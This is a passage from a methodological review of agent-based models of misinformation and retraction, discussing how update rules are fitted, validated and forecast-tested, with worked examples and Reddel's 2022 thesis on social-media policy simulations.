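All four kinds of match can apply to a group's average or to each person in it. The average can match even when no individual does, as with the two bounded confidence agents whose average looked like a partial correction.

*Fooling Yourself* (2026) fits four rules to each participant separately. One rule is Bayesian and leaves beliefs unchanged after an uninformative signal. Another is the same except that it resets beliefs to 0.5 after such a signal. Both have an adjustable setting for people who react too much or too little to informative signals. The other two rules have no such setting and describe people who react only to the latest signal. An extra setting nearly always improves the fit, so the researchers compared the rules with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which penalises each extra setting. They also resampled their participants 10,000 times to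 estimate the uncertainty in the share who followed each rule.

This method finds the best of the four rules for each person, but even that rule may describe the person poorly. The researchers also acknowledge that a person's reactions to informative signals can affect the classification, even though they designed the main comparison around uninformative ones. The method would be difficult to use in retraction experiments, because most of them measure each person's reliance on a claim only once or twice per story. That is too few measurements to estimate even one setting per person with any confidence.

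### Scores and probabilities

A Bayesian model produces a probability that gas cylinders caused the fire, but experiments with people usually count how many of six answers mention the cylinders. The same probability can produce the highest or lowest possible count, depending on how likely the other causes seem. Suppose a reader gives the cylinders a probability of 0.38 and always names the cause that seems most likely. The reader mentions the cylinders in all six answers if three other causes share the remaining 0.62 equally, but in none if arson has all of it.

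The two scales also have different starting points. The warehouse agent gives gas cylinders a 30% chance before anyone mentions them, but people who haven't seen a claim usually score close to zero, probably because it doesn't occur to them.

To compare a simulation with an experiment, a modeller needs a rule that turns the simulation's probabilities into scores. If the modeller assumes only that a stronger belief leads to a higher score, the comparison can test the direction of an effect but not its size. A more exact rule allows a test of size, but fitting it to the same scores gives the modeller another way to make the simulation agree with the data. Asking people for probabilities avoids the problem, though it can change the conclusion. In the 2019 experiment by Desai and colleagues, readers who received a correction scored higher than the control group on inference questions but stated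 lower probabilities.

### Three ways to reach 0.38

Even a perfect match on belief may not show which mechanism produced it. As an illustration, here are three warehouse agents that all start at 0.30, hear the claim and its denial, and finish at about 0.38:

- One uses Bayes' theorem and knows that the police spokesman, when unreliable, denies embarrassing claims 80% of the time.
- One uses weighted averaging, with a weight of 0.5 on the claim and 0.41 on the retraction. Its belief rises to 0.65 and then falls to 0.65 × 0.59.
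- One returns to 0.30 when it remembers the retraction but forgets it one time in five and answers 0.71, so its average answer is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.71.

Three further measurements would distinguish them. The experimenter could ask how reliable the spokesman now seems, wait a week before asking about the fire, or wait until after the denial to reveal that the spokesman habitually denies things. The table is based on the assumptions that both Bayesian updating and the forgetful agent start with a reliability of 0.70 for each source, that the forgetful agent forgets the retraction half the time after a week, and that the averaging agent gives an unknown spokesman a weight of 0.5.

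| Agent | Belief straight away | Spokesman's reliability afterwards | Belief after a week | Belief if it learns of the habit late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, expects denials | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Weighted averaging | 0.38 | No rating | 0.38 | 0.325 |
| Forgetful | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The averaging agent can't use late information because it stores only its current belief, not the messages that led to it. The forgetful agent never uses the spokesman's habit, so the timing makes no difference to it. Asking about the informant wouldn't help, since both agents that track his reliability end with a value just above 0.31.

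The delay is useful only if the experimenter also checks whether people remember the claim. If the forgetful agent also forgets the claim in half of the cases where it forgets the retraction, its average after a week is 0.40, which is hard to distinguish from 0.38.

None of the three agents fits all the human evidence. People lower their ratings of sources that contradict each other, which the averaging agent can't do. In the experiment by Prike and colleagues, people's reliance on claims rose over a week, as the forgetful agent's does. In the experiment by Hey and colleagues, credibility mattered only when readers learned about it early, as with the averaging agent. Readers may well combine all three mechanisms, and testing a simulation only on final beliefs would not reveal this.

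### Predicting what happens next

Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, tried the hardest test on four models. Two were the bounded confidence models of Deffuant and of Hegselmann and Krause. Another came from experimental data, and the fourth, by Duggins, includes psychological traits such as conformity and intolerance. The researchers tuned each model on earlier rounds of a survey and then used it to predict later ones. They scored it against the simplest possible forecast, that nothing changes:

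score = 1 – (model's error / error of the no-change forecast)

A perfect model scores 1, and one only as accurate as the no-change forecast scores 0. If the no-change forecast is off by 4 points and the model by 3, the score is 0.25. The comparison matters because an error of 3 points is hard to judge without knowing how far off a trivial forecast would be.

The procedure mostly worked on artificial data that the researchers had generated with the models, except with the Duggins model, whose results vary a lot from run to run. The researchers then used six topics from the European Social Survey, including trust in other people in Hungary and attitudes to immigration in the UK. They chose these topics because opinions had changed noticeably. The scores clustered around zero. Tuning had mostly made the models "freeze", for example by setting the confidence threshold so low that no agent influenced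 any other.

The model based on experiments did no better, which suggests that a rule can describe people in a laboratory and still fail to predict a population. But the surveys sampled different people each time and didn't record which messages they had received. A retraction experiment controls the messages, so a failed forecast of Hungarian trust is only weak evidence against using bounded confidence to simulate one. A fair trivial forecast to compare with a retraction simulation would be that the next correction will work as well as previous ones did on average.

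### How often modellers check

Starnini and colleagues distinguish calibration, which means estimating a model's settings from data, from validation, which means testing its predictions. Many misinformation papers do neither. Buitrago López and colleagues sorted the 57 papers in their review by method of validation:

| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Simulations with real-world data | 11 |
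| Comparison with real-world data | 11 |
| Surveys | 6 |
| Mathematical proof | 3 |
| Focus group | 1 |

These figures cover conceptual frameworks as well as simulations, so they don't give the share of simulations that were never validated. They may also make the field look more rigorous than it is. One paper under "simulations with real-world data" ran its opinion model on 1,000 users from a Twitter dataset, which makes the starting point realistic but doesn't by itself test the final opinions the model produces. A mathematical proof can show that a model behaves as its equations require, but it can't show that people behave that way. Only the 11 papers that compared results with real-world data, about a fifth of the total, clearly tested a model's output against observations.

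*Comparing models of online misinformation distribution* (Liew, Tian and Li, 2024) found a smaller proportion of unvalidated models, 6 of 28. Ten of the others used Twitter data, far more than used data from any other platform. Twitter posts and shares are a reasonable test of how far a rumour travels but a poor test of belief updating, because whether people share a claim is not a reliable sign of whether they believe it.

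Research on epidemics has similar problems, even though infections are easier to count than beliefs. *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* (2026) reviews 536 agent-based models of COVID-19. Of the papers presenting them, 263 reported calibration and 189 reported validation, but only 12 described a full framework that also included checking the code and testing how sensitive the results were to the settings. Two-thirds of the papers (354) said their results could inform policy, and 209 of those reported no validation. The share reporting validation rose from 22% in 2020 to 43% in 2023.

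Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies of language-model agents relied only on someone's judgment of whether the agents seemed believable. An agent's fluent explanation of why it changed its mind doesn't show that it revises beliefs as people do. The 2026 comparisons with humans are a considerable improvement.

### Changing the update rule

If nobody knows which update rule is right, a modeller can at least find out whether the choice affects the advice. Reddel (2022), in *How We Change Our Minds Matters*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, ran one model of social media with three different rules. It has 1,000 agents, who post and read about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines for 60 simulated days. A few are "disinformers" who never change their minds. The others hold a belief from 0 to 100 and update it after each post they judge to be true:

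- The Deffuant rule is weighted averaging with a small fixed weight on each post.
- Under the sampling rule, the agent usually ignores the post but occasionally moves halfway towards it.
- Under the social impact rule, the size of the move depends on the poster's following, how similar the two agents' beliefs are and how close their relationship is. Agents near either end of the scale are harder to move.

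Reddel tested more than 26,000 policies with each rule, running each policy 30 times. Each policy combined media literacy training, deleting posts, showing posts to fewer people and suspending repeat offenders. Reddel compared the policies on five outcomes: how many agents ended up confident that the vaccines were safe, polarization, engagement, limits on free speech, and the effort users spent checking posts. Reddel then looked for Pareto-optimal policies, those that no other policy beats on one outcome without doing worse on another.

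There were 24 such policies under the Deffuant rule, 22 under the sampling rule and 5 under the social impact rule. All of them gave media literacy training to the whole population, and none reduced the visibility of suspect posts by more than 10%. The outcomes differed more than the policies did. Under the social impact rule, fewer agents became confident in the vaccines and the population stayed more polarized. That difference persisted when Reddel reran the selected policies in 50 other scenarios, although the results for free speech and user effort overlapped considerably.

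Reddel concludes that the choice of rule matters, and notes that the two most common rules in the literature are also the most optimistic. But these two rules are less independent than they look. With the main settings, the Deffuant agent moves 1.9% of the way towards each accepted post. The sampling agent moves halfway after 2.8% of them, an average of 1.4% per post, so it isn't surprising that the two gave similar results.

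The agreement on media literacy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three versions share assumptions that favour media literacy training. An untrained agent believes every post and a trained one judges 80% of posts correctly, while moderators detect only 41% of false posts. Training takes up users' time but doesn't restrict anyone's speech. Under those conditions, training would probably do well with almost any update rule. Reddel lists the simple treatment of training as a threat to the results.

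When Reddel ranked policies only by the number of confident agents, the top policies under each rule included some that trained hardly anyone. Reddel calls this puzzling, and it is hard to reconcile with training being so effective.

No policy in the thesis included a retraction. The choice of rule may matter more for policies that do, as it did for the gradual corrections that Rabb and colleagues simulated.

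### Using models that nobody has validated

The best argument for an unvalidated model is that it can show what a mechanism can produce. Zosh et al. give the example of the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked through simulations by hand and found that even a mild preference for similar neighbours can produce sharply segregated areas. His model showed that strong segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, without being fitted to a real city. Epstein (1999) describes such results as showing that a set of rules is sufficient to generate a pattern. The warehouse network likewise showed that its rules are sufficient to generate opposite updating.

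Showing that a mechanism is sufficient is a limited achievement, though, because several mechanisms may each be sufficient, as with the three agents at 0.38. Larooij and Törnberg report that critics consider models without proper validation "void of meaning". This criticism is fair for a model with many adjustable settings that reproduces a familiar pattern, since the modeller could probably have produced the opposite pattern too. It goes too far for a model like Schelling's, which corrects a mistaken belief about what must be true.

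Policy is different because people act on a model's predictions. Moor-Smith and Carpentras argue that a model that often makes bad predictions should not be used for policy. *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* describes a model used during Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak. The model assumed that the disease could pass between adjacent farms and forecast a much larger outbreak than occurred. The forecast prompted the slaughter of millions of animals. A misinformation model could do comparable harm by making a slow or partial correction look safe.

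Reddel replies that officials who don't use models still rely on assumptions but state them less openly, and recommends running many versions of a model to look for policies that work in all of them. This is a sensible way to choose what to try in a small pilot, but the pilot is still necessary because all the versions can share the same mistake, as they may have done with media literacy. Epidemic forecasters found out within weeks how wrong they had been. Health ministries rarely measure what people believe before and after a correction, so a bad model of belief updating could stay in use for years.
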